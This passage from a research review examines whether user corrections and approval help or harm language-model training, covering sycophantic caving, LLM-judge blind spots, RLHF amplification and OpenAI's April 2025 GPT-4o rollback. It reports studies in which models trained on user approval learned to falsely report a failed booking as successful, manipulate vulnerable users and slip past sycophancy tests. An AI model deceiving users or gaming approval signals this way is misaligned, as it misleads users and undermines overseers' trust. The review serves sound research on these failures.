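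Adding complaints helped about as little. The researchers trained the fine-tuned Mistral model further with KTO, using messages in which users pointed out an error as the negative examples. Its win rate against the untuned model rose by one to four points, depending on the judge. This was encouraging for such noisy data (the detector's precision was 0.43), but the training used only the fact that a user had complained, not what the user said.

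### What complaints added to a stronger model's answers

In work presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps too. They took 1,000 complaints each from LMSYS and WildChat and had GPT-4o-mini, which is stronger than most of the models in those logs, answer each original request twice. It wrote a fresh answer from the request alone and a revision from the request, the original answer and the complaint. A reward model then scored the answers, once with the complaint in its input and once without. The table shows how often the first answer in each pair won.

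| Answers compared | LMSYS, scorer sees complaint | LMSYS, scorer doesn't | WildChat, scorer sees complaint | WildChat, scorer doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh answer against original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Revision against original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Revision against fresh answer | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

The 19% and the 9% are weaker evidence against feedback than they seem. In the earlier pasta example, the revision would be vegan, but a scorer that sees only the first message has no reason to prefer it.

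The 48% is harder to dismiss. The scorer's input included what the user had said afterwards, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the fresh answer without that information, yet the fresh and revised answers came out about even. One possible reason is that the revision prompt also contained the original answer, so GPT-4o-mini may have carried over some of its weaknesses. The comparison can't separate that harm from the benefit of including the complaint. The scorer may also have been inaccurate. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried the same reward model in 2024, it gave their smallest tuned model a 48% win rate where their human annotator gave it 69%, although the two roughly agreed about the largest model.

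Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate GPT-4o-mini's new answers, using 20,000 conversations in each setting. They tested the fine-tuned models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which contains longer and harder requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
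|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, KTO on praise and complaints | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| LMSYS, fresh answers to random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, revisions guided by complaints | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
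| WildChat, fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, revisions guided by complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

On the same set of requests that drew complaints, training on revisions gave higher MT-Bench scores than training on fresh answers in three of the four settings, and about the same score in the fourth. On WildBench, training on revisions gave lower scores in all four settings, by 4 to 20 points. Vicuna finished below its starting score on WildBench, although it had been trained to imitate a stronger model.

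Complaints might still help identify the requests a model handles badly. If so, training on fresh answers to requests that drew complaints should improve a model more than training on fresh answers to random requests. On MT-Bench, it did so in two of the four settings, both with Vicuna (three settings, according to the paper's text). On WildBench, it never did better, though three of the four differences were not statistically significant.

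Training with KTO lowered Vicuna's WildBench score and hardly changed its MT-Bench score, but it helped Mistral, especially with WildChat data. The models trained with KTO had no GPT-4o-mini answers to imitate, so their low scores compared with the other models in the table don't show that the users' reactions were misleading.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear and detailed, and that a model trained to anticipate unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely. This is plausible because each training example pairs the user's first message with an answer that also reflects the second. To avoid this problem in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) separate the fixes a request requires from optional refinements and train on them differently.

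Detection errors probably contributed too, because Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, the unreliable detector discussed earlier, to find the complaints. Even on the easier of two human-labeled test sets, only 69% of the messages it marked as negative feedback were negative feedback. Many of the "complaints" used in training may therefore have been ordinary follow-up messages. The experiment is good evidence against training on everything a detector finds, but it doesn't show how much of the trouble came from users who were wrong.

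### The reply with planted errors

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued that the feedback had been useful but the evaluation had failed to show it. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. To know for certain what was wrong with each answer, they had Gemini 3 Flash introduce one small error of each of four kinds.

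| Planted error | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed causality | Cause and effect trade places | Rising interest rates cause the inflation that in fact caused them |
| Crucial omission | A necessary detail disappears | A database command to delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes everyone |
| Entity swap | A related but wrong name or number replaces the right one | A program imports `numpy` where it needs `pandas` |
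| Reversed logic | A condition or comparison flips | An installer proceeds only if the user is *not* an administrator |

In a human check of 64 of the altered answers, 92% were clearly wrong. The figure was only 59% for creative writing, so the researchers left those prompts out of their main results.

Gemini also wrote three short user messages about each error. The most informative one says how to fix it, for example "You forgot the condition that limits it to inactive users." The second identifies the problem but not the solution, and the least informative is a bare challenge such as "Wrong."

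A second model then revised the flawed answer twice, once with the user's message and once without. Both revisions started from the same flawed answer, which makes the comparison fairer than Liu's in that respect. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B each did the revising. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which saw the message containing the fix, judged whether each revision resolved the issue. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pieces of real feedback, after filtering out feedback that applied only to the person who gave it.

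| Reviser and data | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real feedback | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real feedback | 26% | 53% |

The planted-error figures for Qwen3-8B come from the paper's text. Its detailed tables give 49.2% and 80.8%, a gain of about 32 points instead of 35. With either pair, the small model gained far more than the large one, which could find most of the errors on its own.

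Less informative messages helped less. In the detailed tables, Qwen3-8B resolved 65.9% of the errors when the message identified the problem and 59.5% when it only said that the answer was wrong. For Gemini 3 Flash, a bare "Wrong" raised the rate by about three points over a request to revise without feedback, but on reversed causality it lowered the rate from 84.8% to 79.6%. If the pattern carries over to Lee's experiment on bare challenges, much of the repair there came from the second attempt and little from the challenge itself.

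### Why a judge can miss the repaired answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The results showed the same puzzling pattern as Liu's. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of planted errors, the judge picked the version written without feedback 37.8% of the time and the version written with it 27.2% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. On real conversations, it picked the version written without feedback more often for both revisers.

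Some of those preferences may be justified. If both revisions fix the error, the one written without feedback may be better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked at cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error.

| Reviser and data | Cases | Judge chose the resolved answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 205 | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 574 | 80.9% |
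| Gemini 3 Flash, real feedback | 215 | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, real feedback | 274 | 54% |

They attribute these failures to blind spots that judges share with revisers. A model that can't find an error when revising an answer will probably also struggle to notice it when comparing two answers. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs written by Qwen3-8B. It chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed without help, and 72.2% for errors it had fixed only with feedback. Qwen3-8B was right 67.6% of the time when judging its own revisions, about 13 points below the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

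*S2J* (2025) supports part of this explanation. It found that models better at solving problems were also better at judging answers to them, but that models often misjudged answers even to problems they could solve. So missing knowledge can't be the only cause.

The planted-error study supports the same conclusion. When the judge compared an original o3 answer with its altered copy, it chose the original about 98% of the time. Even if all its failures in that test were among the 205 difficult cases, it would still have recognised the error in at least three quarters of them. Yet it chose the repaired answer in only 54.6% of those cases after Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten both versions. The judge could evidently detect most of the errors when nothing else differed, but often missed them when the rewriting introduced other differences.

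Revisions written with feedback made more corrections to content, while those written without it devoted a larger share of their changes to tone, length and formatting. In a further test, Gemini 3 Flash revised its own unsuccessful revisions. The judge preferred a second revision without feedback to one with feedback by 57.3% to 28.9%. If a developer uses an LLM judge to decide whether user feedback is worth training on, the judge may reject the corrections that the feedback made possible.

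But the blind spot explains less of Liu's evidence than the reply suggests. The reply's judge wasn't given the feedback, so its failures are most comparable to Liu's 19%. The 48% came from a comparison in which the scorer's input included the complaint. Liu's reward model may have used the complaint poorly, but the reply includes no test of that.

Training on answers to wishes that users hadn't yet expressed remains a better explanation for the WildBench losses than the blind spot. The blind spot doesn't easily explain them because GPT-4 was grading answers from 7-billion-parameter models, and according to the reply, a judge should do well when it is much more capable than the model it is judging. In a small additional test with GPT-OSS-20B as the reviser, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the repaired answer 95.2% of the time.

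### What the reply's feedback leaves out

Every message about a planted error is true, so the experiment sets P(wrong | pushback) to 1. It measures how useful valid corrections are, but can't show how often corrections are valid in real use. A model that treated every user correction as true would do very well on this test.

How much this matters can be estimated with a small extension of the earlier rule for challenges. Let *g* be the extra share of wrong answers that the model repairs because of feedback, and *m* the share of objections that are mistaken. Suppose that revising without feedback leaves right answers right, and that a mistaken objection makes the model abandon them at its cave rate, *k*. Feedback then repairs an extra (1 − *m*)*g* of the disputed answers and ruins *mk* of them, so it helps only if

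*m* < *g* / (*g* + *k*).

For Gemini 3 Flash, the gain from a valid correction, *g*, was 9.3 points. Islam and colleagues measured a cave rate of 23.6% for the same model on questions about images. With those values, feedback helps only if fewer than 28% of objections are mistaken. Qwen3-8B gains more from each valid correction (31.6 points, according to the detailed tables), so at the same cave rate, feedback would help it if fewer than 57% of objections were mistaken.

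These thresholds are rough because they combine results from different tasks. Still, estimates from Huang's data suggest that between 39% and 75% of objections to answers that had taken a side were mistaken. In that range, the strong model could lose accuracy by accepting feedback indiscriminately, even if correct feedback were very effective.

The test on real conversations doesn't fill this gap, because it counts a revision as successful if it addresses the user's feedback. That gives an advantage to the reviser that has seen the feedback. If a user wrongly says that Australia's capital is Sydney, not Canberra, a revision that changes the answer to Sydney addresses the feedback. The judge is also told to look for new errors, so it might withhold credit, but its main task is to check whether the revision did what the feedback asked. The researchers acknowledge that addressing real feedback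 doesn't guarantee a better answer, and describe the measure as an approximation.

Human annotators also often disagreed with the judge about whether a real complaint had been addressed. They agreed closely with it on planted errors (kappa 0.81), but only modestly more than chance on 63 real cases (kappa 0.24). The gains on real data (19 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 27 for Qwen3-8B) are therefore much less certain than those on planted errors.

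It also changes how to read the 34% in the judge's results. A judge that prefers the unrepaired answer is mistaken when the error was planted, but in real conversations it may prefer that answer because the user was wrong or because the supposed repair didn't work.

### What the groups still disagree about

The two groups' results are compatible on several points. A specific, true correction helps a model repair its answer, and helps a weak model most. Unfiltered follow-ups are poor training data, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues themselves discarded about half of the feedback they had extracted because it didn't apply to everyone. The groups disagree mainly about whether carefully selected feedback still improves a model when used as training data. The reply involved no training, but it predicts that the benefit will persist with training, and speculates that users may supply information that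 a model can't get from its own judgements or from imitating another model.

Work by other groups offers some support for this. Jin and colleagues found that, after filtering, feedback-guided rewrites did better than fresh answers on their test of what users wanted. Self-distillation from real follow-ups also brought modest gains in following instructions. Peng and colleagues' evidence relates more directly to correctness. Their larger reward model, trained on users' reactions in WildChat, scored 65.6% on a benchmark that tests whether a reward model picks correct answers, compared with 64.4% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On a harder test, in which style can mislead the scorer, it scored 69.7%, while none of the conventional models scored above 62.8%.

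Peng and colleagues suggest that users tend to complain about long but incorrect answers, which would teach the reward model not to favor answers for their length. But its advantage over conventional reward models may come partly from the Qwen3 model it was built on, since they were built on different and often older language models. In a cleaner comparison, drawing the same amount of data from ten times as many users improved the reward model. This would be expected if individual users' errors partly cancel out, though a shared misconception would remain.

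Peng and colleagues also used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scoring answers that Llama generated during training. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with a conventional reward model. Most of the gain came from two tests in which a language model judges the answers, but the score on school mathematics problems also rose, from 83.6% to 87.9%. The average hardly changed when they generated all the answers before training began.

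These results make it hard to argue that follow-up feedback is too noisy to be of any use. But a reward model can learn useful general patterns from labels that are often wrong, so the results don't show that individual factual corrections are reliable.

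## What happens when user approval is rewarded?

Pushback can also affect training through the message that follows it, because a developer who rewards the model for satisfying users may reward it for giving in.

In the Canberra conversation, the user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model correctly answers "Canberra". The user replies, "No, it's Sydney." The model apologises and agrees, and the user writes, "Thanks, that's what I thought." A program that scores each answer by the user's next message would produce two misleading scores. On the 1-to-4 scale that Peng and colleagues use, "Canberra" would probably get a 2 and the apology a 4. If the model had explained that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, the user might have objected again, and the explanation would have scored 1 or 2.

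The high score for the apology could do wider damage than the low score for "Canberra", which mainly affects what the model says about Australia. The apology's score rewards agreeing with a user who has just objected, and a model can do that on any subject.

Much of the approval that follows concessions is deserved, because users who correct a real error are grateful when the model concedes. But mistaken users don't know they are mistaken and may be just as pleased. As an example with invented rates, suppose that 40% of objections are mistaken, and that 80% of users respond warmly when the model gives in, whether or not they were right. Suppose also that 30% respond warmly when the model explains why its right answer is right, and 10% when it defends a wrong answer.

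| How the model treats objections | Approval after valid corrections | Approval after mistaken corrections | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives in | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Gives in only when the user is right | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Never gives in | 10% | 30% | 18% |

A model that always gives in gets more approval than one that handles every objection correctly. If *m* is the share of objections that are mistaken, *u* the approval rate after a concession and *e* the approval rate after a correct explanation, its advantage is *m*(*u* − *e*). The advantage shrinks when fewer objections are mistaken, but it disappears only if mistaken users approve of explanations as often as concessions. Training on user approval would still improve a stubborn model at first, since the model would learn to accept valid corrections as well as mistaken ones.

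Huang found that users push back less often when an assistant endorses their position, which offers some support for the assumption that agreement gets a friendlier response. But endorsing a user's position isn't the same as abandoning an answer after an objection, so Huang's rates can't be used to estimate *u* and *e*.

### What raters reward

Most evidence on how approval and accuracy diverge comes from people who compared two answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 such comparisons from a public Anthropic data set. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model predicted the rater's choice from these features. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly in comparisons it hadn't seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained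 on the same data.

Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Its influence was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points with everything else equal. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

For each of 266 misconceptions, the researchers then compared an answer that agreed with the user's mistaken belief with answers that corrected it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions.

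The 95% exaggerates the appeal of agreement. Each agreeing answer was the one another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections were short and gave no details. Comparing bare corrections with explained ones is more useful, because it suggests that explaining a right answer can make it more popular. However, the crowd workers weren't the people who held the misconceptions. A user who is sure that Australia's capital is Sydney may be harder to persuade.

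Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked in *From Preference Data to Personalization* whether raters prefer agreement even when the user is wrong. In three collections of human ratings, they used a language model to assess users' claims and how much each answer agreed with those claims. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the rater chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which the rater chose the less agreeable one.

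| Data set | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (the source of Sharma's comparisons) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often larger where the user was right, which suggests that much of it isn't sycophancy. The large exception is Chatbot Arena, where people voting on answers to their own questions strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims.

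Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when data contains many valid claims, agreement may be rewarded for good reasons, and the model may still learn to agree whether or not a claim is valid. Valid corrections could likewise teach it to give in to pushback even when the user is wrong. This is an inference, because both analyses concern ratings of answers in general and don't examine replies to pushback separately.

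### When training amplifies agreement

When raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the trained model can develop a strong tendency to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the conditions under which this happens.

Take a conversation in which the user has expressed a false belief. Let *A* be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, and let *r* be the answer's reward. As before, the best solution to the standard RLHF objective weights each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/β). Write *t* for 1/β, so that a larger *t* means stronger optimisation. The probability that the model endorses the belief then changes by

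Cov(*A*, e^(*tr*)) / *Z*,

where the covariance is over the answers the model gave before training, and *Z* is the average of e^(*tr*) over those answers. Training therefore increases agreement with the false belief if agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(*tr*). The same change can be written as

*b*(1 − *b*)(*M*₁ − *M*₀) / *Z*.

Here *b* is the share of answers that agreed before training, *M*₁ is the average of e^(*tr*) among agreeing answers, and *M*₀ is the same average among correcting answers. Agreement increases exactly when *M*₁ is greater than *M*₀. With weak optimisation, agreement generally increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

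Suppose the model gives in to "No, it's Sydney" 20% of the time before training, and the rewards are the invented approval rates from earlier, 0.8 for giving in and 0.3 for explaining. The trained model then gives in 40% of the time at β = 0.5 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1.

With strong optimisation, the average reward can be misleading because the exponential gives great weight to rare, very high rewards. A few explanations with very high rewards could make training reduce agreement even if the typical explanation scored poorly, and a few concessions with very high rewards could make training increase it.

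Since *b*(1 − *b*) is close to zero for a model that almost never gives in, Shapira and colleagues argue that confidence in its own knowledge effectively protects a model from amplification. But this protection weakens as β falls. With the same rewards, a model that gave in once in a thousand conversations would come to give in about 0.3% of the time at β = 0.5 and 13% of the time at β = 0.1.

They also trace the difference in reward to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the ratings, agreeing answers have a higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one is positive. This average can be negative even if raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so servile that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of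 comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.1, so weak optimisation would reduce agreement.

The researchers tested how often three open reward models favour agreement. They used questions on which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. The reward models gave the supportive answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, with slightly higher rates for "Are you sure?" challenges.

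The results for those challenges directly concern pushback and show that a reward model can favour giving in, but the accurate answers scored higher on most prompts. The researchers acknowledge that some of the measured preference may be for the encouraging style of the supportive answers. The reward models were small (about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters), so the rates may not apply to the ones that large companies use.

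In a second test, another language model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward had favoured it and less common on the others, as the theorems predict. But the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so the test mainly shows that the measured preferences carry over to another model's answers.

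The mathematics also gives the smallest reward adjustment that would prevent amplification. If *M*₁ is greater than *M*₀, the developer subtracts log(*M*₁/*M*₀)/*t* from the reward of each answer that endorses the false belief. The researchers didn't test this adjustment in training. It also requires the developer to know which beliefs are false, so the developer would still need to tell users' mistaken corrections from valid ones.

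Lambert reports the question of whether people should rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this practice makes reward models more sycophantic, because raters may reward agreement with their own misconceptions. The Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but the three data sets differ in too many other ways to test it.

### Training on users' reactions

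Researchers have also optimised for users' reactions directly. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) started from 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, a social chatbot from Meta, and the messages users wrote back. The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a reply would get any response, a long response or a cheerful one. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and a classifier selected the best. Crowd workers compared the selected replies with those of the original chatbot, and a language model checked them for unwanted behaviour.

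| Reaction the classifier looked for | Win rate minus loss rate, in points | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any response | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive and at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful and at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only the +12.0 and +9.5 were statistically significant at the 5% level. The other columns show that the choice of reaction strongly affects the results. Selecting for any user response made controversial replies more common, possibly because they provoked users into answering, while selecting for joyful responses made them half as common.

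That is an improvement for small talk, but in factual disputes the same training could discourage right answers, because users rarely respond with joy when told they are wrong. Pang and colleagues measured neither correctness nor pushback, so their results don't show this. Later systems such as WildReward use a language model to judge whether the user was satisfied with the answer. This is a better guide to quality than the length or mood of the user's reply, but it still measures approval.

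In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. They repeatedly collected new ratings and trained the model again.

In one setting, an assistant tried to book travel for the user, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to rate the assistant badly for reporting it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In other settings, it learned to endorse extreme political views and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had been through safety training and almost never behaved this way in most settings.

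In therapy-like conversations, the researchers varied the share of users who would reward the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% would, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the rest appropriate advice. But the researchers had made the vulnerable users easy to recognise by including hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

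If the same thing happened with pushback, a model might learn to give in only to users who seem likely to reward it. A test with one scripted objection could easily miss that. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than they had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on the harmful behaviour. Filtering out problematic conversations with an LLM judge worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the model to learn subtler manipulation.

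All the approval in these experiments was simulated, and none of them tested what happens when users mistakenly correct right answers. They are therefore better evidence of what strong optimisation for approval can do than of how often it would happen with real users. Later work is more realistic in some respects. Wang and colleagues' OpenClaw-RL updates an agent while people use it. Kongsilp's agent was trained on failures that simulated customers had thanked it for, and it showed a milder version of the booking problem.

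### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it had become too eager to please. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when teaching its models how to behave.

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, published on 2 May, says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI also believed that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025).

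An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal could have this effect. Suppose the primary reward is 0.2 higher for a right answer than for a concession, while the reward based on user ratings is 0.5 higher for the concession. If the developer takes a weighted average of the two, the concession scores higher once user ratings make up more than 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%, of the total weight. Below that weight, the developer could still use the ratings to improve other answers without favoring the concession. OpenAI's account concerns sycophancy in general, not concessions after pushback.

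The tests before launch also relied partly on user approval. OpenAI says its A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new model, measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will do well in such tests. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, some testers thought the model was slightly "off", but positive A/B results persuaded the company to launch it.

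It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. The news summary attributes it to overtraining on them, but OpenAI's more cautious assessment doesn't separate their effect from that of the other changes. To measure that effect, OpenAI would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the new reward signal. The episode is good evidence that a company can release a sycophantic model after training on user approval, but weaker evidence that this training caused the sycophancy.

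In its first post, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help when users later discover that an answer was wrong, but a user who never learns that Canberra is Australia's capital may remain satisfied with the answer "Sydney".

### Evidence for other causes

Selecting answers by reward can also reduce sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose among up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt users' wrong suggestions or repeat their mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to their tastes. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when that training began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

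In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) found that the result can depend on the reward model. They had a language model comment on poems that users said they liked or disliked, and measured how much its praise depended on the user's opinion. As the number of candidate comments grew, this dependence decreased when they selected comments with Starling-RM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but increased when they used the larger UltraRM.

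The paper suggests that Starling-RM may favour sycophancy less because it learned only from AI-generated preferences, whereas UltraRM also learned from human preferences. Starling-RM may also have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy. The Starling result comes from only 100 poems. A language model trained by reinforcement learning against Starling-RM was also slightly more sycophantic than a related model without that training. The study shows that optimising for a standard reward model doesn't always increase sycophancy, but it concerns feedback on poems, not pushback.

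A reward can also favour agreement without human approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on scores from LLM judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising these values produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect. Even without further training, placing a matching user profile directly before the user's message raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models.

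A study of pushback itself provides the clearest evidence that caving can have another source. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public training data, by challenging 1,000 of its correct answers with 11 objections. The model abandoned 12% of the answers before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32% afterwards.

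The developers built nearly half of the DPO pairs by taking the preferred answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. They didn't compare the answers, but assumed that the larger model would usually answer better. Qwen3-32B also caved 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B in the challenge test. Training only on these pairs produced a cave rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

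A search of about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers in the training data found only 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none showed a model giving in. Preferred answers endorsed the user's position slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% compared with 6.4%). When just one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time. On the surface, then, the data rewarded correcting the user.

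The trained model can pick up many differences between the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers, apparently including how readily each one caves. In 15 experiments with different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between their cave rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's cave rate. KTO and five other methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers had similar effects. Training the model only to imitate the preferred answers raised caving by less than half as much as DPO did.

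Deleting the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for the effect didn't remove it. So a developer who removes every rewarded concession from a chat log might still produce a model that caves, if the model that wrote the preferred answers caves more than the one that wrote the rejected answers. Choosing answers from a varied pool of models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, caused a smaller increase in caving.

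Like many tests of caving, this one challenged only right answers, so the model with the 0.6% cave rate may have stopped changing its answers altogether. The models also had to reply briefly, which may have prevented them from checking the objections. The study doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B caves so readily. If it learned to do so from rewarded approval, the neutral data passed the effects of that approval on to another model.

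## How can valid corrections be separated from mistaken ones in the data?

A developer with a log of user objections can discard some, check some against the facts, weight some more heavily than others, or adjust the training to account for the remaining errors. The reply "No, it's Sydney" is a useful test of these methods because several of them can fail to catch it.

### Does the feedback apply to everyone?

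A scope filter removes feedback that concerns only the user who gave it, like the request for vegan pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues prompted a language model to count feedback as relevant if it identified a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety issue or missing crucial information, and as irrelevant if it was purely subjective or specific to one user's situation. Their filter kept 47.9% of real feedback.

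The human reviewer accepted 86.1% of the sampled verdicts, rejected 7.3%, and didn't know enough to assess the rest. But the reviewer was judging whether each label suited the kind of feedback. The guidelines warn against dismissing an objective complaint as personal or treating a matter of taste as universal, but they don't mention factual complaints that are false. They also don't mention looking claims up, which the study's guidelines for checking planted errors allow. The 86.1% is therefore good evidence that the filter can tell factual complaints from matters of taste, but little evidence of whether those complaints are correct.

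It is unclear whether the filter would reject "No, it's Sydney". A model that knows the capital could reject the message because the message identifies no real error. But the prompt also instructs the model to decide whether feedback is objective or subjective, and a claim about a capital city is objective even when false.

The filter can increase the share of false claims in the training data. Suppose that 52 of 100 complaints are personal and that 20 of the other 48 rest on a factual mistake (the 20 is invented). The share of complaints that rest on a factual mistake would rise from 20% to 42% if the filter removed all the personal complaints and nothing else.

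Li and colleagues use a stricter test. They have a model split each follow-up into separate points and compare each point with the original request. A point is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer to the request must satisfy it, and a "Spec", or optional refinement, if an answer could ignore it and still be valid. Points that conflict with the request, belong to a different request or are too vague to act on are "Null". In real conversations, only 18% to 19% of the points were Fixes, and only Fixes change the model's default behaviour.

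In principle, this test excludes mistaken corrections, because "Sydney" is not a valid answer to the question about Australia's capital. But the test is applied by the model the developer is about to train (Qwen3-8B or Ministral3-14B), which has no outside source to consult. If that model also gets the capital wrong, it will label the mistaken correction a Fix. Li and colleagues found that assigning the labels without showing the model the original request lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score from 66.4 to 64.0. This result supports judging feedback in context, but it doesn't show how many false claims the labels excluded.

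### Checking the claim itself

To find out whether a correction is valid, the developer has to check both the original answer and any alternative the user proposed. If the answer was wrong and the alternative is right, the developer can train the model towards the alternative. If both are wrong, the developer should label only the original as bad. If the original was right, the developer should discard the objection or use it as an example of a mistaken correction.

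Checking only the answers that drew objections saves a lot of work. In the earlier illustration with a 98% accurate model, 8 of the 57 disputed answers were wrong, while a random sample of 57 would contain about one error. But this kind of checking would miss the 12 other errors, which drew no objection.

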